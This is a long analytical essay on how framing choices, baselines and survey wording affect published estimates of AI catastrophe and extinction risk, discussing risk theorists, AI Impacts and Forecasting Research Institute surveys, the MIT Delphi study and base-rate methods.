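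People can't guard against every danger, and in *Risk and Culture* (1982) the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked how they choose. A review in The New York Review of Books that year retells one of their examples, a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for concern. Douglas and Wildavsky argue that groups focus on the dangers that help hold them together. In their view, a protest group whose members can leave whenever they like needs a large outside threat to keep them, and global, irreversible damage suits that purpose well.

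The psychologist Paul Slovic extended the argument to the numbers that experts produce. In *The Risk Game* (1997), he writes that there is no such thing as "real risk", although dangers are real. An engineer's estimate of the chance of a nuclear accident depends on people's judgments about how to structure the model and what inputs to use. Slovic compares risk to a game. Games have no single essential feature, and he thinks the same is true of risks. People may describe a risk by its probability, its fairness or whether anyone consented to it. Whoever sets the rules largely determines which solution will look rational, so he wants the public to help set them. He had argued this at greater length in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1997), which the journal *Risk Analysis* republished in 1999.

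### What someone has to choose first

An assessor has to decide which harms to include. In an example from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, a regulator could assess only dioxins, a narrow class of pollutants, or thousands of chlorine compounds together. The choice matters a great deal to the chemical industry. An AI assessor similarly has to decide whether to count only deaths or also lost jobs, surveillance and the decline of democratic government.

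The choice of whose losses to count can reverse a trend. Slovic reports that between 1950 and 1970 coal mines became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per employee. This can happen when productivity rises quickly. For example, if each miner digs twice as much coal and is 10% more likely to die, deaths per ton fall by 45%. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal will see this as an improvement, but a union leader concerned with the risk to each miner will not.

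For AI, the choice may be whether to count only people alive today or also people who could live later. Compare a 2% chance that AI kills 800 million people with a 0.1% chance that it kills all eight billion. The expected number of deaths is 16 million in the first case and eight million in the second. But someone who also counts future generations may think extinction is far worse, because it would prevent them from ever being born. Multiplying deaths by their probability is also a choice, which Hansson (2005) calls normatively controversial.

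The time span matters too. If a catastrophe were certain to happen in 2099, a policy that delayed it until 2101 would cut the risk by 2100 from 100% to zero.

Finally, the assessor needs a baseline. Suppose medical AI causes 10,000 deaths a year through its mistakes and prevents 50,000 that doctors would have caused. That is 10,000 more deaths than a perfect machine would cause, but 40,000 fewer than the doctors it replaced would have caused.

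Assessors can make some of these choices visible. The National Academies mention some methods that estimate each kind of harm separately. Others they mention, including one from Fischhoff and colleagues in 1984, give extra weight to qualitative features of a risk. Readers can then see which values went into the total, but someone still has to choose the weights.

### A weak claim and a strong one

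All this supports the weak claim that which question people ask depends on their values, but the question then has a definite answer. Deaths per ton fell and deaths per employee rose, and a government and a union can agree on both facts. The strong claim is that without a framing, there is no fact for an estimate to be right or wrong about.

Slovic insists that dangers are real, although his denial of "real risk" sounds like the strong claim. The risk researcher John Adams (2016) goes further in a chapter also titled *Risk and Culture*, arguing that all risk is perceived because it concerns the future, which exists only in the imagination.

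The obvious objection is that whether people die doesn't depend on what anyone calls the event. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books made this objection to Douglas and Wildavsky, using their own example of the Hima, cattle herders in Uganda. The Hima must fast between eating vegetables and drinking milk, because they believe their cows will otherwise suffer. The rule helps keep them separate from neighbouring farmers. But a person eating vegetables doesn't make cows ill, whereas most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. The reviewer complained that the book doesn't emphasise this difference, though most people would want to know it before deciding whether to worry.

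Adams's examples also fit the weak claim better. People who live beside a fast road often complain that it is dangerous, and highway engineers respond with maps that show few accidents. The maps may be accurate, but there may be few accidents because the residents are frightened. Parents forbid their children to cross, and old people stay on their own side. The engineers are describing how many accidents happen when everyone is this careful, while the residents are concerned with what would happen if they relaxed. Both questions have answers, although it would be wrong to answer the second by experiment.

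Adams himself relies on death counts when he disputes a claim that Britain's seat-belt law saved 60,000 lives in 25 years. That would be 2,400 a year, which he says is more than the number of car occupants who died each year before the law. His argument works only if the number of deaths doesn't depend on the values of the person counting.

The objection doesn't fully refute the strong claim. Whether AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 is a matter of fact, but a 2% chance that it will is a judgment. Terje Aven, a risk scientist interviewed on a University of Stavanger podcast (2025), makes a similar distinction. He accepts that a risk assessment is a social construction, but not that the event it concerns must be one. A judgment can also depend on evidence without depending on values, since two people who care about different things could look at the same evidence and both say 2%.

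It is harder to judge whether an existential catastrophe other than extinction has happened. Suppose that in the year 2100, billions of people live in comfort while machines make every important decision. Two historians could agree on every detail of that world and still disagree about whether humanity had suffered a permanent and severe loss. They could settle the question with a precise test, such as whether people can still switch the machines off. But their choice of test would depend on their values, and a forecaster who doesn't know which test they chose cannot give a useful probability.

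The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reaches a similar position in *Risk* (2010), rejecting both the view that physical facts alone determine a risk and the view that risk is independent of them. Hermansson, in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"* (2012), accepts that people can describe every risk in several ways and that values and emotions are involved, but argues for keeping objectivity as an ideal.

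### One collapse under two descriptions

Most writing about AI and extinction describes a sudden disaster. Toby Ord, for example, treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock, which could be modest, causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

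She illustrates this with an imagined scenario set in 2040. Fakes have become so convincing that people can't tell which documents are genuine. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Hijacked household devices attack power grids. Government surveillance has reduced citizens' trust in their governments.

Consider an invented continuation in which electricity, food supplies and public health steadily deteriorate, killing 3% of the remaining population every five years. After 30 years, about 17% are dead. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a catastrophe requires more than 10% of humanity to die within five years, so an assessor who uses it would record six lesser disasters and no catastrophe. Another assessor, who looks at the 30 years together, would record one of the worst catastrophes in history, even if the two agreed about every death.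 They might also disagree about whether AI was responsible, since the immediate causes of death would be hunger, cholera and war.

A longer time span would remove part of this disagreement. But Kasirzadeh also makes a causal claim, that disruptions from AI can reinforce one another. Suppose five kinds of disruption each have an independent 10% chance of happening in a decade, and that society can survive any two of them but not three. Someone who examines them one at a time will conclude that none is an existential risk and that the total risk is therefore zero. But the chance of at least three happening is about 0.9%. If weak institutions tripled the chance of each disruption to 30%, the chance of at least three would be 16%, about 19 times as high.

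Kasirzadeh's thought experiment doesn't establish whether disruptions reinforce one another this strongly, which is an empirical question. Societies also repair themselves between shocks, and if they do so quickly enough, the damage doesn't accumulate. She doesn't try to say how much damage would be too much. Without such a threshold, people could describe almost any harm from AI as a step towards collapse.

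### How a community settles on a description

Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton did not consider the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's present-day harms, "existentially serious" and said that his own "are different". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of those harms may be the early stages of what Hinton fears. The boundaries of AI safety are also in dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a simple definition of the field, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, doesn't match how its researchers and organisations often think and talk.

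In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study how the AI safety community forms its beliefs. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one community, which sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They imagine a computing student who joins a society, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. By then, many of the people whose opinions she trusts will have read the same things.

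The Future Fund's prize offers evidence both for and against this criticism. The Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. The offer suggests that the community was willing to hear that it was too worried. But the prize was for better answers to the Fund's own question. An analysis showing that AI was likely to cause a slow collapse without anyone losing control of a machine would not have changed the estimate, which covered only loss of control.

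Ahmed and colleagues say that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating its claims, but that doesn't show that the claims are false. Climate scientists also train together, read the same journals and compete for the same grants. The fear is much older than the community. Kasirzadeh traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Irving Good between 1950 and 1966. Effective altruists' money can't explain why those people were worried, though it may help to explain why so many others now are. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues more mildly that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers escaped academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

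Douglas and Wildavsky's theory fits this history only partly. They expected alarm to come from protest groups on the border of society and complacency from the powerful institutions at its centre. But Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies, is among the alarmed.

### The missing baseline

People who agree on which harms to count may still not know what to compare an AI risk with. An engineer can ask how dangerous a nuclear reactor would be without its containment building, because the reactor could still generate electricity. In AI, the safety measure often can't be separated from the product in this way. Training a model to follow instructions and stay within limits makes it both easier to control and more useful, so few people would want a model without that training. A world full of such models is therefore a poor baseline for measuring what safety work achieves.

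This isn't true of every safeguard. A company can remove a filter that blocks questions about pathogens and still have a useful chatbot, so an assessor can compare the risk with and without the filter.

For AI as a whole, "the risk without mitigation" could mean several things. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if companies keep today's safeguards while their systems become more powerful, 5% if they improve the safeguards as far as customers demand, and 2% under a new law. The law removes nine-tenths of the risk when measured against the 20% and three-fifths when measured against the 5%, so its supporters and opponents can each quote a correct figure.

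Safeguards can also change behaviour. Adams argues that drivers who wear seat belts feel safer and drive less carefully, which shifts some of the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. The example is contested, since road-safety organisations credit Britain's seat-belt law with saving many lives, but something similar could happen with AI. A company that trusts its controls may give its systems access to bank accounts or laboratories it would otherwise have withheld. An assessor who assumes the company would use AI the same way without the controls will then overstate how much the controls help.

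### Estimates that change the risk

The residents' belief that the road is dangerous keeps the number of accidents down. A published estimate of AI risk could have the same effect. Suppose the risk would be 10% if nobody published anything, and that each percentage point in a published estimate prompts precautions that remove half a point of risk. If an institute publishes 10%, the risk falls to 5%, so its estimate is twice the true figure. If it publishes p%, the risk becomes (10 − p/2)%. The estimate matches the resulting risk only when p is about 6.7, so the institute could publish an accurate estimate of about 6.7%.

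Sometimes no figure the institute could publish would be right. Suppose a government ignores estimates below 5% and acts on anything higher, and that acting would cut the risk from 10% to 1%. If the institute publishes a figure below 5%, such as 3%, the government does nothing and the risk stays at 10%. If it publishes a higher figure, such as 10%, the government acts and the risk falls to 1%.

Publishing an estimate could also increase the risk, for instance if a rival government took a high estimate as proof that AI was powerful and rushed to build it. These effects do not support the strong claim. An estimate changes the risk by changing what people do, as a fire alarm does, but whether a catastrophe happens is still a matter of fact.

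A published estimate may also influence later estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI as Normal Technology* that the medians from the 2022 tournament have become a powerful anchor. Forecasters whose prizes depend on predicting one another's answers could repeat those medians. If they did, similar medians from a second tournament would be weak evidence that the first tournament had been right.

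### Estimates that depend on policy

The institute can avoid its problem by publishing two figures, a 10% risk if the government does nothing and a 1% risk if it acts. Both can be right whatever the government decides. Conditional estimates also remove the need for a natural baseline, because the reader can compare two policies without deciding what a world with no mitigation would look like.

An estimate that depends on some condition other than policy doesn't show how much policy would change the risk. The Future Fund's 15% assumed that AGI would arrive but left policy open. A forecaster who expected a 25% risk under lax policy and 5% under strict policy, and who thought the two equally likely, would answer 15%. A forecaster who expected a 15% risk under either policy would give the same answer, so a government could not tell from that figure whether it was worth acting.

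Conditional estimates can mislead when governments choose policies because of the danger. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 2% risk, and that a strict law would halve the risk in either case. Governments can partly tell which is true. They pass the law 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is fairly safe. The risk given that they pass the law is

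0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%,

and the risk given that they don't is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%.

The law halves the risk but looks harmful because its passage is a sign that AI is dangerous. To measure the law's effect, the institute should ask forecasters to imagine that the government passed it for an unrelated reason, such as a coin toss.

The government will either pass the law or not, so only one of the two forecasts can ever be compared with what happens. The institute also has to say which catastrophes it is counting. Suppose that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would cut the chance of a sudden takeover from 4% to 2% but raise the chance of a slow collapse from 3% to 6% by concentrating power. A government that counted only takeovers would adopt this policy, but one that also counted collapses would reject it because the total risk would rise from about 7% to about 8%.

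## How far estimates move when the question changes

Researchers can measure how much the framing of a question moves people's estimates. An extreme case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveyed 912 American college graduates to compare them with the participants in its 2022 tournament. When FRI asked for a percentage, the graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, FRI first showed people the odds of some other events, many of them rare, and then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

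A difference this large can reverse a decision. Suppose the £10 billion rule in the earlier example halves the chance that AI kills everyone. At the same £1 million a life, the rule is worth its cost if that chance starts above 1 in 400,000. The graduates' first median is 8,000 times higher than that threshold, and their second is 75 times lower.

The graduates' answers were steadier when comparing dangers. Their median for extinction from all causes fell from 5% in the first survey to 1 in 15 million in the second, while the figure for AI went from two-fifths of that total to half of it. The answers may be a fair guide to how much of the danger the graduates attribute to AI, even though they are a very poor guide to how much danger the graduates think there is.

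### Percentages, odds and examples

FRI changed the number format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. The format could matter because most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, and anything smaller needs a decimal point. People mostly hear "1 in X" about lotteries and freak accidents, so that format may lead them to think of a large X.

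The ten examples alone could also have changed the estimates. They included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Anyone who feels that extinction is less likely than being killed by lightning then has to give an answer below 1 in 300,000, whatever the format. The graduates were also answering for a second time, and some may have thought about it more.

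Many of the graduates probably had no number in mind until FRI asked for one. If so, both surveys recorded a vague feeling that extinction is unlikely, and the question largely determined which number they gave.

Experts' estimates might move less. The superforecasters in FRI's tournament answered in percentages, and their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, so the format didn't stop them from giving very small numbers. That doesn't show how they would react to the examples. FRI has been working on better ways to elicit low probabilities, but nobody appears to have published the same comparison for experts or superforecasters. Katja Grace, who leads a series of surveys of AI researchers, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that to her knowledge the effect had been seen only once.

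Grace doubts that this framing effect undermines the 5% median from her own 2023 survey. She argues that a researcher who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many others gave 10% or more, and those answers are also unlikely to be attempts at a tiny number. This is a good reply to the suggestion that people were rounding, but it is less convincing about people who choose 5% because it sounds like "unlikely". The graduates' 2% can't have come from rounding 1 in 30 million either, yet it disappeared when the question changed.

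She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher figures than those who haven't. If reflection usually led people to tiny numbers, we would expect their figures to be lower. But worried people have more reason to think about the subject, and even someone who has thought about AI for years may never have compared its risk with that of lightning.

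### A narrower event with a higher probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Each respondent received, at random, one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What causes the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
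|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The risk of a catastrophe from AI advances includes the risk of one caused by people failing to control advanced AI, so the narrower risk can't be higher than the broader one. Yet the researchers gave the narrower risk a higher probability. The groups were random, so they should have held similar opinions, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between their means less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the broader risk and 10% for the narrower one.

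Naming a cause probably makes the catastrophe easier to picture, and people tend to judge an event more likely when they can picture it. Some respondents may have read "inability to control" so broadly that it covered almost every AI disaster, but that would only make the two answers equal. It would not explain why the answer to the narrower question was higher.

The contradiction is smaller than the doubled median suggests. Respondents favour round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. In the loss-of-control group, 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 41.2% in the group with the fewest such answers. That difference of about ten percentage points was enough to double the median.

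Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted herself. Someone who sees both versions can notice that her answers conflict and adjust them. This is a reason for caution about estimates that pass a coherence check, such as those of FRI's expert panel, because estimates given side by side may be more consistent than the forecaster's opinions.

The 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two points, which could easily be chance. Perhaps the researchers think nearly all of the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time span. An extra group with a ten-year limit would have helped to show which.

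Grace and colleagues also asked nearly everyone to suppose that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. One would expect a higher figure than in the other questions, because this one assumes very powerful AI and "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment.

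The answer boxes could plausibly explain the difference. People who are unsure often drift towards an even split between the options, which is 50% for an event that either happens or doesn't and 20% each for five outcomes. The question about outcomes also reminds people that AI might turn out well, and its earlier position in the survey could have contributed.

In the *FAQ*, Grace concludes that a median of at least 5% is robust, because four versions of the question produced it. This shows that the median holds up under modest rewording. But all four versions asked for percentages, so they can't show whether the median would also hold up under the change that moved the graduates' estimates. The mean is less robust, but it is more useful for calculating expected losses because it reflects how high the highest answers are.

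Small changes in wording don't always change people's answers. Grace and colleagues gave one group a definition of AI safety research, but only half the group saw a version that included work on reducing bias as an example. The two halves gave almost identical answers about how much priority society should give such research. However, they answered on a verbal scale, and most people find it easier to choose "more" than to estimate a small probability.

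AI Impacts carried out the latest edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median for the first question in the table was 10%, twice the 2023 figure. According to Portfolio, the mean was 18.3%, up only about two points. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had chosen 5% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%. Researchers may have become somewhat more worried, but the doubling exaggerates the change for the same reason as before.

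### Dates that depend on the description

The same surveys found much larger effects when they asked about dates. AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines will be able to do this for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a world where machines can do all the tasks should be one where they can do all the jobs, or very nearly. The dates by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance are decades apart:

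| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives them as 45 and 122 years ahead. The two answers have differed by at least 56 years in every survey, which is more than either answer has changed from one survey to the next. A newspaper that compared the answer to one question in one survey with the answer to the other question in the next could report a large shift in expert opinion, in either direction, when nobody had changed their mind.

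Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and they don't attribute all of it to the description. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work might make full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have imagined employers replacing their workers, although the question was only whether machines could do the work.

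A cleaner test kept the event the same. Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until machines would be that likely to manage every task. The other half saw fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability for each. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance after 34 years. Both formats ask for the same opinion, and AI Impacts doesn't know which is more accurate. It combines the two sets of answers with equal weight to get its published date of 2047.

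Some of this difference could come from how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. Suppose someone in the fixed-dates group gives a 5% chance after 10 years, 10% after 20 and 25% after 50. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so the analyst has to estimate that date from the fitted curve, and the estimate would change if the curve had a different shape.

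*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys. These results justify the warning, since they come from published AI researchers who are used to working with numbers. But we can't assume that framing changes risk estimates as much as it changes dates, because the risk questions varied much less.

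### Boxes, labels and arguments

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, based on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of 89 attendees who completed a survey both before and after the talk. The survey used the general risk question from AI Impacts. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the AI researchers' 5% in 2023.

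Much of that gap is presumably due to who chooses to attend such a talk. But Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removes some of the ways a catastrophe might be avoided. That is a different question, and someone with consistent beliefs could well give a higher answer to it. The survey also took place more than two years later, after a period of rapid progress in AI.

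The answer formats also differed. AI Impacts let researchers type any number, whereas the Harvard audience chose one of seven ranges, each with a verbal label. "Possible but unlikely" meant 20–40%, which the analysis counted as 30%. The lowest range, "very unlikely or impossible", covered everything under 5% and counted as 2.5%. If someone believed the risk was 1 in 30 million, the recorded estimate would have been 750,000 times too high. Because five of the seven ranges were above 20%, people might also have assumed that high answers were normal.

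The survey is better evidence of the effect of hearing arguments, because each person answered the same question twice. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answer, by about one box each, and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answer and none raised it.

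Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk, so some people may have changed their answers because they could tell what was expected. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Still, the pattern by experience is believable, since eight weeks of argument in FRI's adversarial collaboration barely moved people who already held firm views. If newcomers move by a whole answer box in an hour, the results of a survey of the general public may depend heavily on what people have recently heard.

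Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the well-known statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other polls with the same wording found that 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Since the wording was the same, the differences must come from who was answering, when, and in what setting.

### Catastrophes that cost $100 billion

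Defining catastrophe differently can produce an alarming estimate even without any wording effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes MIT FutureTech's Delphi study, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming governments and companies took no further AI-specific precautions, the experts' mean probability of catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

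A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The $100 billion threshold is about $12.50 per person worldwide. If experts added up losses over the five years, fraud costing $20 billion a year would just about reach it without killing anyone.

We can therefore learn almost nothing about extinction from these figures. Suppose two experts both give a risk a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. One expects a huge financial loss and puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion. The other thinks half of the catastrophes she has in mind would kill everyone, so her estimate of extinction is 10%. Both have answered the question correctly. Their answers imply only that neither can put the chance of extinction from that cause, over the same five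 years, above 20%.

News reports have blurred the differences between these questions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", and gives the financial threshold only later. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* first reports Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills all humans, then presents the Delphi study's estimate, also 10%, as less alarming. The article explains what the study counted as a catastrophe, but the questions are so different that neither estimate is more alarming than the other. Someone who agreed with Hinton would probably give the Delphi question a much higher answer than 10%.

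The studies also use different averages. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the best-known figures from AI Impacts are medians. In the 2023 survey, the same set of answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so comparing one study's mean with another's median could suggest a threefold difference even if the answers were identical.

The 24 risks also can't be added up to get a total, because the categories overlap. A bioweapon designed with AI, for example, could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the 18 were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 85%. If every catastrophe fell under the risk with the highest figure, the total would be only 21.5%. FRI's panel gives some reason to doubt the 85% figure, since its median estimate of the chance of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was only 62%.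 But the Delphi panel also counted intangible harms, so the two figures don't have to agree.

The scale also equates human and financial harm at different rates at different levels. Its threshold for catastrophe is a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Two levels lower, the upper limit of "substantial" harm is 99 casualties or $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level might not be equivalent, and that an authoritarian regime nobody can remove might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

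The five-level scale could also have raised some estimates. Even in a scenario with practical, cost-effective precautions, the panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. One of these risks is AI that works less accurately for some groups of people than for others, which can do serious harm but seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years. An expert with no real opinion who divided her probability evenly across the five levels would put 20% on the catastrophic one. If a quarter of the panel did that and everyone else put nothing there, the mean would be 5%. There is no evidence that this happened, but asking a second group to use a scale with more levels at the bottom could test it.

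Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, relies more on the number, arguing that most risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That may be right for a million deaths, but it is much less clear for a financial loss of $12.50 per person, and the published figure doesn't separate the two.

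FRI corrected a similar slip in its own report. It had asked its panel what share of the panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly, and had presented the average answer of 23% as the probability of rapid progress. A comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the corrected wording and credits titotal with an important role in the change. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panellists will say "rapid" sees no chance of a majority saying so, and she may also think that the 23% will be wrong.

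### Separating the format from the examples

FRI's two surveys of graduates fill only two of the four boxes needed to find out what moved them:

| | No examples | Examples of other events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | ? |
| 1 in X | ? | 1 in 30 million |

If the format caused the whole drop, people who saw the examples and answered in percentages would still say 2%. If the examples caused it, those people would say about 0.000003%, and people who answered "1 in X" without examples would say 1 in 50. If the two contributed equally, the missing medians for both groups would be around 1 in 39,000. Perhaps neither has much effect alone, and people give tiny numbers only when they have both a convenient way to write them and something to compare them with.

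To find out, researchers could randomly assign AI experts to the four versions, keeping the definition of extinction and the deadline the same in each. Every expert should answer only once, so nobody adjusts a second answer to fit the first. In the percentage version, the chance of dying from lightning would appear as 0.0003%. Another group could see only fairly common events, since a list that includes winning the presidency may itself lead experts to think the answer should be tiny.

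This experiment wouldn't need many people. If experts' answers typically differ from the average by a factor of 100, a study of 200 experts, with 50 in each group, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a format effect of sixfold or more, and the same chance of detecting an effect that large from the examples. By comparison, the graduates' answers moved by a factor of 600,000. AI Impacts already assigns different questions at random to more than a thousand researchers, so it could run the whole experiment within its next survey.

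Researchers could quickly and cheaply test the versions on language models first. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models AI Impacts' general question and collected more than 3,000 answers in five runs. The median was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in 2023. Kauk used only one wording, so this agreement doesn't show that the models' answers would stay the same if the format changed. The models may also be repeating published surveys from their training data. A trial on models could expose a confusing question, but it couldn't replace the experiment on people.

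If the experts' answers did change with the format, the researchers would still have to find out which format to trust. They could add questions about rare events whose frequency is known, such as fatal air crashes or deaths from particular diseases, and see which format brings experts closer to the right answer. Suppose experts overestimate these frequencies a hundredfold when they answer in percentages and are roughly right when they answer "1 in X". That would be a reason to suspect that a 5% estimate of extinction risk is also too high, but not to divide it by a hundred, because an expert may know much more about AI than about air crashes.

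## Whether past events supply a base rate

There have been no AI catastrophes, so nobody can compare an expert's guess about them with the number that occurred, as they can for fatal air crashes. Some forecasters therefore start from a base rate, which is how often catastrophe followed in cases that seem similar, and adjust it for whatever makes AI different.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff defends this approach by citing research on forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that people make more realistic estimates when they look at past cases than when they think through the details of the case in front of them. Tetlock reports that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate.

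A forecaster using this method chooses a reference class, counts how many of its members ended in catastrophe, and adjusts the result for what she knows about AI. Suppose 1% of the members ended in catastrophe, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose she also knows something about AI that is four times as likely in a case that ends in catastrophe as in one that doesn't. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 99, or a probability of about 3.9%.

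### Counting when nothing has happened

If none of the cases ended in catastrophe, the observed frequency is zero, but few people would conclude that a catastrophe is impossible. The usual remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened S times in T trials, the rule gives a chance of (S + 1)/(T + 2) that it will happen in the next one (Epoch AI, *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*). The rule assumes that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before the first trial.

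Under Laplace's rule of succession, if none of n past cases was a catastrophe, the chance that the next one will be is 1/(n + 2). *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives the example of someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past eight days. By the rule, she should think there is a one in ten chance that it won't rise tomorrow.

Applied to AI, the rule gives very different answers depending on which past cases are used to frame the risk. If AI is the next in a line of ten transformative technologies, none of which caused a catastrophe, the chance of one is 1/12, or about 8%. With a list of 100 technologies, it is about 1%. If the cases are the 3,000 centuries that humans have survived, it is about 0.03% for the next century. A forecaster who switches from the list of 100 technologies to the list of ten makes her estimate about eight times higher without learning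 anything about AI.

Freitas-Groff's estimate depended on how he counted past inventions that someone might have expected to wipe out humanity. He put the chance that a new one would cause extinction within ten years at 4.5% when he grouped them into categories and 0.5% when he treated each invention separately. His figures imply ten categories and about 91 inventions. His starting assumption also favours rates near 0 and 100% more than Laplace's does, which changes the formula to 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of categories or inventions. Under Laplace's rule, the ten categories would have given 8.3%.

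People who agree on the historical record can still get different base rates, depending on how they divide it into trials. Suppose a technology has existed for ten years without a catastrophe, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years. If she treats the past decade as a single trial, Laplace's rule gives 33%. If she treats it as ten one-year trials and applies the rule year by year, she gets 48%, and as the trials get shorter, the result approaches 50%. The choice of trial length makes little difference for a record as long as humanity's, but it matters for AI agents, which have been in wide use for only a few years.

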